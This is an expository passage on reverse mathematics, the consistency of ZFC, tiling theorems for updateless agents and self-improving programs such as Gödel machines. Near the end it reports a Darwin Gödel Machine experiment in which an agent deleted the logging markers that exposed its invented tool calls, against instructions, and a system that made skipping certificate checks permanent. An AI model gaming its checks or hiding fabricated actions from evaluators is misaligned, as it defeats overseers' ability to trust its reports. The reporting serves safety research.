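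The following argument derives the axioms of ACA0 from the theorem that every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers converges. Simpson (2006) gives a slightly different version of the argument in *Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic*.

Let f be a function from numbers to numbers that never takes the same value twice. We can think of f as an infinite list without repetitions. We want to show in RCA0 that the range of f, the set of all numbers in the list, exists.

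1. For each k, let c_k be the sum 2^(−f(0)) + 2^(−f(1)) + ... + 2^(−f(k)). RCA0 supplies this sequence, because each term takes only a finite calculation.
2. The sums increase. They never exceed 2, because f doesn't repeat itself and so each of the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... occurs at most once.
3. By the theorem, the sums converge to a limit c.
4. To find out whether a number n is in the list, search for a k such that c − c_k is less than 2^(−n). The search succeeds, because the sums come as close to c as we like.
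5. If n appeared after place k, it would add 2^(−n) to the sum, and c − c_k would be at least 2^(−n). So n is either among f(0), ..., f(k) or not in the list at all.
6. A program that consults f and c can therefore decide whether n is in the list. RCA0 supplies every set of this kind, so the range of f exists.

For example, suppose f(0) = 3, f(1) = 0, and the limit is 1.2. Then c_1 = 1/8 + 1 = 1.125, and the remaining terms add up to only 0.075. If 2 came later in the list, it would add 0.25, which is too much, so 2 is not in the range.

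The existence of ranges is enough to prove arithmetical comprehension. Suppose infinitely many numbers n satisfy "there is an m with R(m, n)". If we go through all pairs (m, n) and write down n the first time that R(m, n) holds, we get a list without repetitions whose range is the set of these numbers. This handles formulas with one quantifier, and repeating the step handles any number of quantifiers. The usual textbook proof of the convergence theorem works in ACA0, so the theorem and arithmetical comprehension are equivalent over RCA0.

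The argument also explains why RCA0 cannot prove the theorem. A program can list the programs that eventually halt, but no program can decide which programs are on that list. If f is this list, the sums c_k are computable but their limit is not, because computing the limit would let us decide which programs halt. Ernst Specker published a computable sequence of this kind in 1949.

A failed reversal can also lead to a proof from weaker axioms. In *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program*, Simpson (1988) describes his work on the theorem that the differential equation y′ = f(x, y) with y(0) = 0 has a solution near 0 whenever f is continuous there. The textbook proof uses the Ascoli lemma, which is equivalent to ACA0. Simpson tried to derive ACA0 from the existence theorem and couldn't, so he looked for a proof in WKL0. He found one that was much harder than the textbook proof but showed that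 the theorem doesn't need an axiom as strong as ACA0. He then derived weak König's lemma from the theorem.

### Why WKL0 matters for Hilbert

WKL0 is conservative over PRA for sentences of the form "for every x there is a y with R(x, y)", where a calculation can decide R. If WKL0 proves such a sentence, then there is a primitive recursive function f for which PRA proves that R(x, f(x)) holds for every x. The result covers universal equations, the sentences that mattered most in Hilbert's program. It also covers claims that a program halts on every input, which a consistency proof alone would not justify.

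Friedman proved this in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives it from three theorems. Leo Harrington showed that adding weak König's lemma to RCA0 yields no new arithmetical theorems. Friedman showed that RCA0 proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA with induction restricted as in RCA0. Charles Parsons showed that PRA can match every theorem of this restricted PA that has the form "for every x there is a y with R(x, y)".

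Harrington's part is surprising, because weak König's lemma supplies paths that no program can compute. The outline of his argument is:

1. Suppose that RCA0 does not prove an arithmetical sentence P. Then there is a countable structure of numbers and sets that satisfies RCA0 but in which P is false.
2. This structure may contain an infinite tree without containing a path through it. Harrington used forcing, Cohen's method from set theory, to add a path without adding any numbers and without violating the axioms of RCA0.
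3. Doing this for every tree, including the trees that arise from the added sets, produces a structure that satisfies WKL0.
4. The numbers are still the same, so P is still false. Therefore WKL0 does not prove P either.

Someone who accepts only finitary reasoning could not accept this proof, since it is about infinite structures. In 1985 Wilfried Sieg overcame this difficulty by giving a primitive recursive procedure that turns any WKL0 proof of a sentence of the right form into a PRA proof. PRA can verify that the procedure works.

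WKL0 proves much of ordinary mathematics, including that every continuous function on a closed bounded interval has a maximum and an integral. It also proves Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, Gödel's completeness theorem for logic, and the Hahn–Banach theorem for separable spaces, a basic result about infinite-dimensional spaces. Simpson gives an application to number theory, where mathematicians often prove facts about whole numbers by contour integration, which uses complex numbers and limits. One can formalize this technique in WKL0, so any theorem of the right form proved this way also has a proof in PRA. Simpson and Douglas Brown defined a stronger system, WKL0+, which proves further theorems about infinite-dimensional spaces and is conservative over PRA in the same way.

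In January 1986, Simpson estimated that one can formalize "at least 85% of existing mathematics" in WKL0, WKL0+ or stronger systems that are also conservative over PRA. He did not count theorems, and he left out highly set-theoretical topics. His figure also covers conservative systems that nobody had yet defined, so it does not measure how much one can formalize in WKL0 alone.

WKL0 also cannot prove some theorems from a first course in calculus. Over RCA0, the convergence of bounded increasing sequences implies all the axioms of ACA0, which includes PA and therefore proves Con(PRA). So, assuming PRA is consistent, no extension of RCA0 that proves the convergence theorem is conservative over PRA. Many textbook proofs use this theorem, and a mathematician must find other proofs to stay within WKL0, as Simpson did for differential equations. The 85% figure therefore depends on how often such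 replacements exist.

### Is it part of what Hilbert wanted?

Simpson, who identifies finitary reasoning with PRA, calls these results a partial realization of Hilbert's program. But WKL0 includes PRA, so by Gödel's second theorem PRA cannot prove Con(WKL0) unless PRA is inconsistent. So if finitary reasoning is PRA, nobody can give the finitary consistency proof Hilbert asked for, even for this small part of infinitary mathematics.

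A finitist can use WKL0 one theorem at a time by converting each WKL0 proof into a PRA proof and checking the result. As with other reductions, this does not let an agent that acts on PRA proofs approve in advance a successor that uses WKL0.

Simpson replies to several other objections. One is that the work is patchwork, because mathematicians have to re-prove theorems one at a time, whereas Hilbert hoped to justify everything at once. Simpson answers that many branches of mathematics depend on a few existence theorems, and once WKL0 proves those, the rest follows routinely. He adds that Gödel's theorem makes some loss of generality unavoidable. Another objection is that WKL0 expresses no recognizable philosophy of mathematics and looks like an ad hoc choice of axioms. But reverse mathematics has shown that weak König's lemma is equivalent to more than a dozen well-known theorems that mathematicians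 proved for their own reasons, so it is hardly an arbitrary axiom.

Simpson admits that proofs in WKL0 are sometimes much more complicated than the standard ones. He compares this with the nineteenth century, when Karl Weierstrass replaced arguments about infinitely small quantities with longer arguments about limits. Hilbert had praised that change as a model for his own program. The comparison is only partly fair, because WKL0 can't prove that bounded increasing sequences converge, as Weierstrass's methods could.

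The result depends on identifying finitary reasoning with PRA. Kreisel's account extends finitary reasoning to PA, so even ACA0 would be reducible, because it proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA. On Ganea's narrower account, PRA itself goes beyond finitary reasoning, so a reduction to PRA does not amount to a reduction to finitary reasoning. Simpson considers only a small extension, which would admit functions such as Ackermann's that grow too fast to be primitive recursive, and he thinks it would add few reducible theorems.

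One can also ask whether the reduction makes anyone more confident. Simpson grants that it doesn't make infinitary proofs more reliable as formal derivations, but he thinks it shows that their finitary conclusions are true of the real world. This will matter to someone who trusts PRA and doubts infinite sets. Someone who never doubted infinite sets learns instead how little of their strength a given theorem requires.

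### Updateless decision theory

The 2025 tiling theorems in *Understanding Trust* also have explicit premises. Demski and colleagues consider an agent at different moments of decision. The agent at one moment trusts the agent at another if, given the chance to modify that other version of itself, it does not prefer to do so. A design tiles if the agent at earlier moments trusts the agent at later ones. The paper describes its results as "mathematical sketches".

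Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent normally updates its beliefs on its observations and then picks the best action. A UDT agent instead uses its original probabilities to choose the action it would have wanted to commit to before making the observation.

A standard example is counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that updates on this will refuse, since paying can now only lose money. A UDT agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10) and a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

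An agent that wishes it had made a commitment has a reason to rewrite itself so that it keeps the commitment. A UDT agent already acts as if it had made the commitment, so one would expect it to leave itself unchanged. The tiling theorems state conditions under which it does.

The theory has two versions. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time. For an observation o, it takes the action a with the highest expected utility, supposing "my policy responds to o with a". UDT 1.1 compares complete policies and adopts the best one.

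The difference matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose twice between a red and a green button. After the first choice, we erase its memory of that choice and tell it that it is now making the second. It wins $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If a UDT 1.0 agent believes that its other choice is probably red, red looks better, because pressing red will probably win $5 and pressing green will probably win nothing. UDT 1.1 compares policies that cover both choices and picks green twice.

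### Three theorems and their assumptions

The first theorem shows that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, provided the world is fair. A fair world may punish an agent for walking east, which it could have avoided, but not for being written in C++. The formal assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies have the same expected utility if they have the same effective policy. To get a policy's effective policy, we replace each act of self-modification with a pretence that looks the same from outside, and have the policy itself prescribe the actions that the modification would have forced. For example, if the original policy has a robot rewire itself to turn left, the effective policy has it pretend to rewire itself and then turn left.

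The proof is short:

1. Take any self-modifying policy π, and let π′ be its effective policy.
2. π′ contains no self-modification, so it is its own effective policy. Thus π and π′ have the same effective policy.
3. By Policy Fairness, they have the same expected utility.
4. Whatever a self-modifying policy can achieve, some policy without self-modification achieves as well. So UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers the former.

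The conclusion still allows an agent to replace its reasoning with a fixed list of the actions it would have taken anyway, because the agent would be indifferent between the two.

Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because a UDT 1.1 agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. The agent never has to trust a later decision that it cannot foresee, so the theorem avoids the problem that the Vingean principle describes. They turn to UDT 1.0, which leaves later choices open.

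According to the second theorem, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if Policy Fairness and a further assumption, Policy Coordination, both hold. Policy Coordination means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, judged separately, looks at least as good as the agent's own action. This can fail in the button game, where pressing green twice is the better policy but each green press looks worse when the agent considers it alone. To see why the theorem holds, suppose the agent's policy includes a self-modifying action. The effective version of that policy is just as good overall, by Policy Fairness, so its ordinary action must look at least as good as self-modifying, by Policy Coordination.

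The third theorem reaches the same conclusion from five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification:** Each self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** Modifying oneself to take an action later is worth exactly as much as pretending to do so and then taking that action anyway.
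- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** Consider the best pair of actions, one for now and one for later. The agent expects at least as much from the description "the best action now, and later whatever the calculation of the best pair selects" as from that pair when it names the two actions explicitly.
- **Action Coordination:** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also the later part of the best pair.
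- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** The agent is certain that it will choose its actions by the rule of UDT 1.0, although it need not know which actions these will be.

The proof compares a self-modifying action with ordinary actions. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the modification is worth as much as an ordinary action now combined with the forced action later, which is worth at most as much as the best such pair. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can expect at least as much if it acts well now and lets the calculation of the best pair determine its later action. By Action Coordination, this later action is also the one that looks best by itself, and by Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent will take it. So its best ordinary action now is worth at least as much as the modification.

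### Which assumptions are too strong?

Demski and colleagues reject their own second theorem as an explanation of trust because it rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent considers its own decisions good. They call the third theorem's restrictions on self-modification severe, since a real agent could change many responses at once or make a change that leads to others. They think these restrictions could be much looser, but expect some to remain. An agent that learns from experience cannot find out how good a permanent change is, because it never sees all the consequences.

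They also call Faith in Joint Argmax "rather strong". The agent must know, or overestimate, how good its choice will be, even if it doesn't know what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A player with limited time may reasonably value "whatever I come up with" below the best move perfect calculation would find. The assumption thus comes close to violating the Vingean principle, which the third theorem was meant to respect.

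A related weakness is that the proof contains expectations about expectations, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The 2013 theory of self-describing probabilities shows how to do this without contradiction, but no program can compute those probabilities.

Logical induction is computable, but it doesn't fit UDT well. UDT acts on the agent's original probabilities, and a logical inductor's first prices can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act on what it later works out wherever that is an advantage. They illustrate this with a version of the counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased and you first see some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what you would do after seeing those tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. But if the predictor averages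 over every set of practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and always pay. A designer would like a UDT agent to use the results of its own calculations in the first kind of case and ignore them in the second. Demski and colleagues have no theorem that shows how to do this. One difficulty is that nobody has settled what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

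### What a reversal would add

All three theorems give assumptions that are sufficient for tiling. A counterpart to reverse mathematics would also derive those assumptions from the fact that an agent tiles.

Policy Fairness, for instance, is not necessary. A world could fine an agent $1 for every self-modification. Such a world is unfair in the sense of the first theorem, because a policy that self-modifies does worse than its effective version, but the agent still has no reason to modify itself. The paper remarks that some fairness assumption seems necessary, since a world could punish agents that tile. That is right, but this argument justifies excluding only worlds that reward self-modification, and Policy Fairness also excludes worlds that discourage it.

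For UDT 1.1, a weaker condition is both necessary and sufficient for the agent never to strictly prefer a self-modifying policy. The condition is that no policy has a higher expected utility than its effective version. This assumes that the agent may face any menu of policies that includes the effective version of each policy on it. The condition is sufficient by nearly the same proof as before. It is necessary because the menu may contain only a self-modifying policy and its effective version. If the agent does not strictly prefer the self-modifying policy, then that policy has no higher expected utility than its effective version.

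This equivalence is not very informative, because the condition nearly restates tiling. The reversal in the previous example from analysis is more informative, because there a theorem about limits implies an axiom about which sets of numbers exist. A comparable result about agents would derive a fact about an agent's beliefs from its willingness to leave itself unmodified.

The third theorem is the natural place to look for a reversal. Its assumptions about belief don't follow from tiling in a single decision problem, because an agent that can't modify itself tiles trivially, whatever it thinks of its later choices. A reversal would have to fix some assumptions as a base, for example Fine-Grained Fairness and Limited Self-Modification, and then require the agent to tile across a wide range of problems. Given that base, tiling means that the agent never expects more from fixing a later action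 now than from taking its best ordinary action and leaving the later choice open. Faith in Joint Argmax, Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure together imply this, but something weaker might be enough. The paper's appendix reaches the same conclusion from different versions of the first two, and doesn't show that either set of assumptions implies the other.

Any system with limited computing power probably lacks Faith in Joint Argmax. The third theorem then doesn't apply to it, but this doesn't show that the system will want to change itself. A designer could treat the failure of an assumption as a warning only if there were a proof that the assumption is necessary.

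## How did mathematicians carry on without a proof of consistency?

Most mathematicians don't check which axioms their theorems need. They treat ZFC as the standard, use any method it allows, and don't wait for a proof that it is consistent. When a theorem needs more than ZFC, they customarily include the extra assumption in its statement, as in "if there is an inaccessible cardinal, then ...". If someone derived a contradiction from ZFC, mathematicians would look for the axiom responsible and weaken it.

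Mathematicians have repaired inconsistent systems before. Frege's system supplied a set for every property, which let Russell derive a contradiction from the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo published axioms under which a property can only pick out members of an existing set, and ZFC grew out of them. In 1971 Kenneth Kunen showed that a large cardinal axiom proposed by William Reinhardt contradicts the axiom of choice, and set theorists stopped combining the two. Jean-Yves Girard found a contradiction in the first version of Martin-Löf's type theory, and Martin-Löf revised it. Mathematicians kept their ordinary theorems about numbers and functions through all of these repairs.

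### Reasons to believe that ZFC is consistent

Mathematicians have used ZFC and its predecessors for about a century without finding a contradiction. This record supports some axioms better than others. Most proofs use only a small part of ZFC, so they would not expose a contradiction that depends on the replacement axiom, which states that if a rule assigns a set to each member of a given set, the assigned sets together form a set. Set theorists use replacement constantly and also study much stronger theories, which would be inconsistent too if ZFC were. Their failure to find a contradiction is therefore better evidence that ZFC is consistent than the success of calculus is.

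The record covers only proofs short enough for people to find, though. Suppose we add to PA the false axiom that PA has a proof of 0 = 1 with at most N symbols. The new theory is inconsistent, because checking every proof up to that length refutes the axiom within PA. But Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that, if PA is consistent, any refutation of the axiom in PA has a length of at least some fixed root of N, so if N is large enough, nobody will ever find the contradiction.

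Another reason for confidence is that ZFC seems to describe a universe of sets. This universe is usually pictured as built in stages, where each stage adds every set whose members all appeared earlier. If this universe exists and has enough stages, the axioms are true of it, and true statements cannot contradict one another. The picture also explains how ZFC avoids Russell's paradox. No set can be a member of itself, so the sets that are not members of themselves are all the sets. No stage contains them all, so they do not form a set.

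But anyone who accepts this universe has already assumed at least that ZFC is consistent. Frege also thought he knew what his axioms described, and they turned out to be inconsistent. The picture of sets formed in stages gives only weak support to the axiom of replacement, because it doesn't settle how far the stages continue. The same kind of argument is much more convincing for PA, which needs only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

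People also point out that independent formalizations agree. Logicians have based mathematics on sets, on types and on functions, and the resulting systems prove largely the same theorems. This agreement is good evidence that ZFC captures what mathematicians do, but it adds little to the case for consistency. Relative consistency proofs connect these systems, so an inconsistency in one would often carry over to others. Lean's logic, for example, can prove that ZFC has a model, so if ZFC is inconsistent, Lean's logic is too.

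### Two mathematicians who doubted arithmetic

Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, doubted even PA. We explain a number as something we can reach from 0 by repeatedly adding 1, and we take induction to follow from this. But PA allows induction for formulas that quantify over all numbers. Nelson thought this circular, because it uses the finished collection of numbers to settle what belongs in it. In *Predicative Arithmetic* (1986) he rebuilt part of arithmetic without that form of induction. He kept addition and multiplication but could not show that 2^n exists for every n.

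In September 2011 Nelson announced a proof that PA is inconsistent. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found an error in his outline, and he withdrew the claim within days. His objection to induction doesn't depend on finding a contradiction, so the error didn't affect it.

Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, argued in a 2010 lecture that mathematicians should take the possible inconsistency of arithmetic seriously. Gentzen's consistency proof did not reassure him, because it relies on an intuition that every descending sequence of ordinals ends. He suggested learning to build reliable proofs in theories that might be inconsistent, by checking each proof separately in a constructive type theory. This works well for a proof that a number with some property exists, since one can run the program contained in the proof and test the number it produces. It is harder to see how such a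 check could cover a claim about all numbers.

Few mathematicians share these doubts about PA. But Nelson's objection shows that confidence in PA depends on accepting the natural numbers as a definite collection, and no later theorem has removed the need for this assumption.

### An unprovable theorem of ordinary combinatorics

Before 1977, most of the arithmetical sentences known to be unprovable in PA came from logic, like Con(PA), and working mathematicians could ignore them. Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington then found one that looks like a normal theorem about colouring finite sets.

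It strengthens the finite version of Ramsey's theorem. In the finite version, for any k, c and m, there is a number N such that, however we colour the k-element sets of numbers from 1 to N with c colours, there is a set H of at least m of those numbers whose k-element subsets all have the same colour. For example, if k = 2, c = 2 and m = 3, then N = 6 is enough. PA proves this finite version.

Paris and Harrington added the requirement that H have at least as many members as its smallest member. The set {3, 8, 20} meets it, but {4, 8, 20} does not. The strengthened theorem is true, and an argument with infinite sets proves it:

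1. Suppose it fails for some k, c and m. Then for every N there is a bad colouring, which is one with no suitable H.
2. If we ignore the largest numbers in a bad colouring, what remains is still bad. The bad colourings therefore form an infinite tree that branches finitely at each point.
3. Such a tree has an infinite path, which gives a single colouring of all k-element sets of positive whole numbers.
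4. By the infinite version of Ramsey's theorem, there is an infinite set whose k-element subsets all have one colour.
5. Let s be its smallest member. Its first m members, or its first s members if s is larger, form a suitable H. All of them lie below some N, which contradicts the choice of a bad colouring for that N.

PA can prove the result for each fixed k, but not for all k at once, because the general statement implies Con(PA). The rough argument starts with a colouring that records how certain formulas behave. The theorem gives a long list of widely spaced numbers for this colouring. Whenever one of the formulas begins "there is a y", searching up to the next number on the list gives the same answer as searching up to any later one. Bounding the quantifiers in this way turns any finite set of PA's axioms into true statements that one can check by calculation. So no finite set of the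 axioms leads to a contradiction, and PA is consistent.

After this result and the similar one about Goodstein sequences, mathematicians still accepted the proofs that use infinite sets, and they concluded that PA was too weak to prove the theorems.

### The axioms behind Fermat's last theorem

Fermat's last theorem states that x^n + y^n = z^n has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, with help from Richard Taylor. In *Andrew Wiles' Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, Wheeler (2023) traces the proof's citations. Wiles cites Barry Mazur, who leaves out some proofs and refers readers to work by Alexander Grothendieck and Jean Dieudonné that uses universes.

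A Grothendieck universe is a set so large that the usual operations on its members never lead outside it. Grothendieck wanted to treat huge collections, such as all the sheaves on a geometric object, as sets, so he assumed that every set belongs to a universe. This assumption is equivalent to assuming that there is an inaccessible cardinal above every infinite size, so ZFC cannot prove it unless ZFC is inconsistent. Taken literally, the published proof of Fermat's last theorem relied on universes, so it showed that the theorem follows from ZFC plus this assumption.

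This did not put Fermat's last theorem in much doubt. The theorem is a universal statement that one can check case by case, so the four-step argument from Hilbert's program applies. If ZFC plus universes is consistent, the theorem is true, because a counterexample would have shown that the system is inconsistent.

Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem exposed a gap in the custom of stating extra assumptions. Shipman (1999), in *Another gap in Wiles's proof?*, objected that a standard book on the proof is full of references to Grothendieck's work, but that he could find no mention of universes as an assumption. Experts had told him that universes can always be eliminated, and he asked which theorem guaranteed this. No fully general theorem can guarantee it, even for universal statements like Fermat's Last Theorem. Con(ZFC) is also a universal statement, and ZFC plus universes proves it, but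 ZFC alone cannot if it is consistent. Someone therefore had to examine the methods in Wiles's proof to find out whether it needed universes.

*FLT and ZFC, again*, a later discussion on the same mailing list, includes an anonymous expert's reply to such worries. The expert said that Grothendieck knew in the 1960s which results he wanted but not what people would need later, so he chose universes for generality. Friedman answered that he already knew this. He wanted to know how far below ZFC one could go, and whether PA, PRA or something weaker would be enough.

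McLarty (2011), in *The Large Structures of Grothendieck Founded on Finite Order Arithmetic*, did the work that others had assumed was possible. Finite order arithmetic deals with numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those, and so on up to any fixed finite level. Repeatedly taking the set of all subsets, starting from the natural numbers, shows how weak it is:

- ZFC proves that all the sets in this sequence exist and that they form a single set.
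- Zermelo's set theory, which lacks replacement, proves that the nth set exists for every n, but not that they form a single set.
- Set theories at the level of finite order arithmetic prove that the 12th set exists, and likewise for any other specified number, but not that the nth set exists for every n.

The main difficulty was doing without replacement. Grothendieck's methods often build an infinite sequence of objects, each from the one before, and textbooks then use replacement to collect the sequence into a set. McLarty instead first finds a set large enough to hold the whole sequence, then picks the objects out of it. He adds a theory of classes, which covers collections as large as Grothendieck needed but proves nothing new about sets. This recovers the general theorems in Grothendieck's main treatises. No weaker foundation would do for these tools in general, because just one of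 the structures they use is already as strong as finite order arithmetic.

Fermat's last theorem may need much less. Logicians widely expect that PA proves it, and Angus Macintyre has sketched a possible proof, but nobody has written one out. McLarty (2010) notes in *What Does It Take to Prove Fermat's Last Theorem?* that the answer also depends on what one means by "proof" and "use". The experts were right that universes were dispensable, but for about 16 years their confidence rested on familiarity with the methods rather than on a published argument.

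### Gödel's search for new axioms

In a 1947 essay, revised in 1964, Gödel proposed that mathematicians look for new axioms to settle questions that ZFC leaves open. He described two ways to justify a new axiom. It might follow from a better understanding of what a set is, as he thought some axioms about inaccessible cardinals did. Or it might have so many useful and checkable consequences that mathematicians would accept it much as physicists accept a theory.

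The proposal has had some success. In the 1980s Donald Martin and John Steel showed that large cardinal axioms settle many questions about sets of real numbers with simple definitions. The axioms imply, for example, that every such set has a well-defined length. They also prove new universal equations, including Con(ZFC).

Large cardinal axioms have not settled the continuum hypothesis, Gödel's main example of a question that new axioms might decide. In 1967 Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed that the usual large cardinal axioms neither prove nor refute it, if they are consistent, because forcing can change its truth value without destroying the large cardinals. Among other proposed axioms, Martin's Maximum implies that the hypothesis is false, while one that Hugh Woodin has proposed as part of his "Ultimate L" program implies that it is true. Joel David Hamkins argues that there are many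 equally legitimate universes of sets and that the question has no single answer.

Mathematicians can work around this disagreement by stating the continuum hypothesis as an assumption when they use it. Whether they assume it or its negation makes no difference to arithmetic.

### A program that waits for a proof

Mathematicians adopt axioms and methods on evidence that falls short of proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that has to prove that a change to itself is useful before making it. The program works as follows:

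1. It starts with some method for solving problems, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and its goal.
2. The searcher looks for a rewriting program together with a proof that running it now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.
3. If it finds such a pair in time, the machine runs the rewriting program, which may replace any of the code, including the proof searcher.

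If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching, so the proof also has to account for every better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is worth more than waiting for an alternative.

His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove from those axioms. Even consistent axioms can prove false results. For example, a machine that used the consistent but false theory PA plus the denial of Con(PA) could prove that a harmful rewrite was useful. If the machine's life is short and predictable enough for its axioms to settle every comparison by calculation, consistency rules out false results. Otherwise, the designers have to assume that what the axioms prove about utility is true.

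Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, but replies that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". Mathematicians gained a great deal from the axioms of ZFC without being able to prove them consistent, which suggests that humans can. He is more persuasive about small changes, such as doubling the speed of one of the machine's subroutines, which the machine may easily prove is worth the moment it takes to install.

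### A program that tests its changes

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with tests. They argue that nobody can prove in practice whether, say, an extra tool will help a coding agent, because that depends on how the underlying language model behaves.

Their system begins with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model never changes. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies logs of its own performance, suggests an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new version on 10 programming tasks, and on more if the new version does well. It archives every version that runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low.

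Zhang and colleagues ran 80 steps on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. They also tested the best SWE-bench agent with other language models.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, subset of tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

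The best agents could replace a single passage in a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and could make several attempts at a task and choose among them. The smaller gain on the full Polyglot benchmark suggests that the 50 tasks used during the search overstated the winning agent's improvement. But the gains with other models show that the changes were not specific to one model.

Two comparison runs did worse. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest working version, so one bad change held back every later version. The best agent in the main SWE-bench run, by contrast, had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. A Gödel machine would not have made those changes without a proof that they would help later.

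In a separate experiment, the system cheated on the measure it was supposed to improve. The language model sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to reduce this behaviour and scored its agents from 0 to 2. The agent's code added special markers to its log whenever it used a tool, and the scoring program treated any markers in the model's own text as evidence of a fake call. One agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Another got a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them. It still invented tool calls, but the scoring program could no longer detect them.

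The agents in this experiment could not see the scoring code. In other cases, when agents could see it, they gamed the scoring more often. The researchers discovered the trick by examining what the agent had changed.

Other developers have turned from proofs to tests. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that practical self-improving systems rely on statistical estimates and external benchmarks. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which other researchers introduced in 2026, the evaluators evolve along with the agents they judge.

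### Can any automatic check be reliable?

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask what a program that approves or rejects updates could guarantee. They call such a program a gate and require it to always reach a decision. A gate is sound if it approves only real improvements, and complete if it approves all of them.

They prove that no gate is both, even for a very simple measure of quality in which a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise.

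1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Construct a program q that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. If the gate approves, q outputs 0. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1. A program can refer to its own code in this way by a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, much as Gödel's sentence refers to itself.
3. If the gate approves q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound.
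4. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

Moser and colleagues concede that their result is close to Rice's theorem, the classical result that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what other programs compute. They extend their result to a search program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. Randomness doesn't help. If a gate tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on every input, a program can try every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority answer, which would give a sound and complete gate. Hiding the gate's code may stop an attacker from constructing q, but q still exists.

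It is easy to achieve one guarantee without the other. For instance, a gate that rejects every update is sound but misses every improvement. A more useful sound gate, like the Gödel machine's, approves an update only when some sound theory proves that it is an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate still misses infinitely many improvements. The old program may score 0 because it runs forever, and no formal theory can prove every true statement that a program runs forever without also proving false ones.

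Both guarantees hold again if we limit the time for running each program, the number of proposals, and the time for generating each one. A gate can then run every proposal up to the limit and compare the results. The program q is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which would exceed its time limit. The limits can vary, as long as the gate can calculate them beforehand.

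The restored guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises at each step while the true score falls. With four tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
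| Third | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A gate that measures only answers given within the time limit approves both updates. No program in this example refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss here.

Longer tests would not have caught the agent that removed its markers, because the scoring program checked for the wrong thing. The agent did score higher, so a gate that is sound for that score would have approved it. The theorem that restores the guarantee helps only to the extent that the score measures what the designers care about.

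Later versions can also inherit a fault that the tests introduced. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a system that rewrites both its agents and its own method of improving them. The experimenters included tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which normally trigger a warning. In response, the system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions kept the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

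## Does the history of logic carry over to reasoning agents?

Researchers who study reasoning agents often cite Gödel's and Löb's theorems, but few have compared their own problem with what logicians did after 1931. Most of their comparisons with the history of logic concern an earlier achievement, the precise definition of a proof.

### Who has made the comparison

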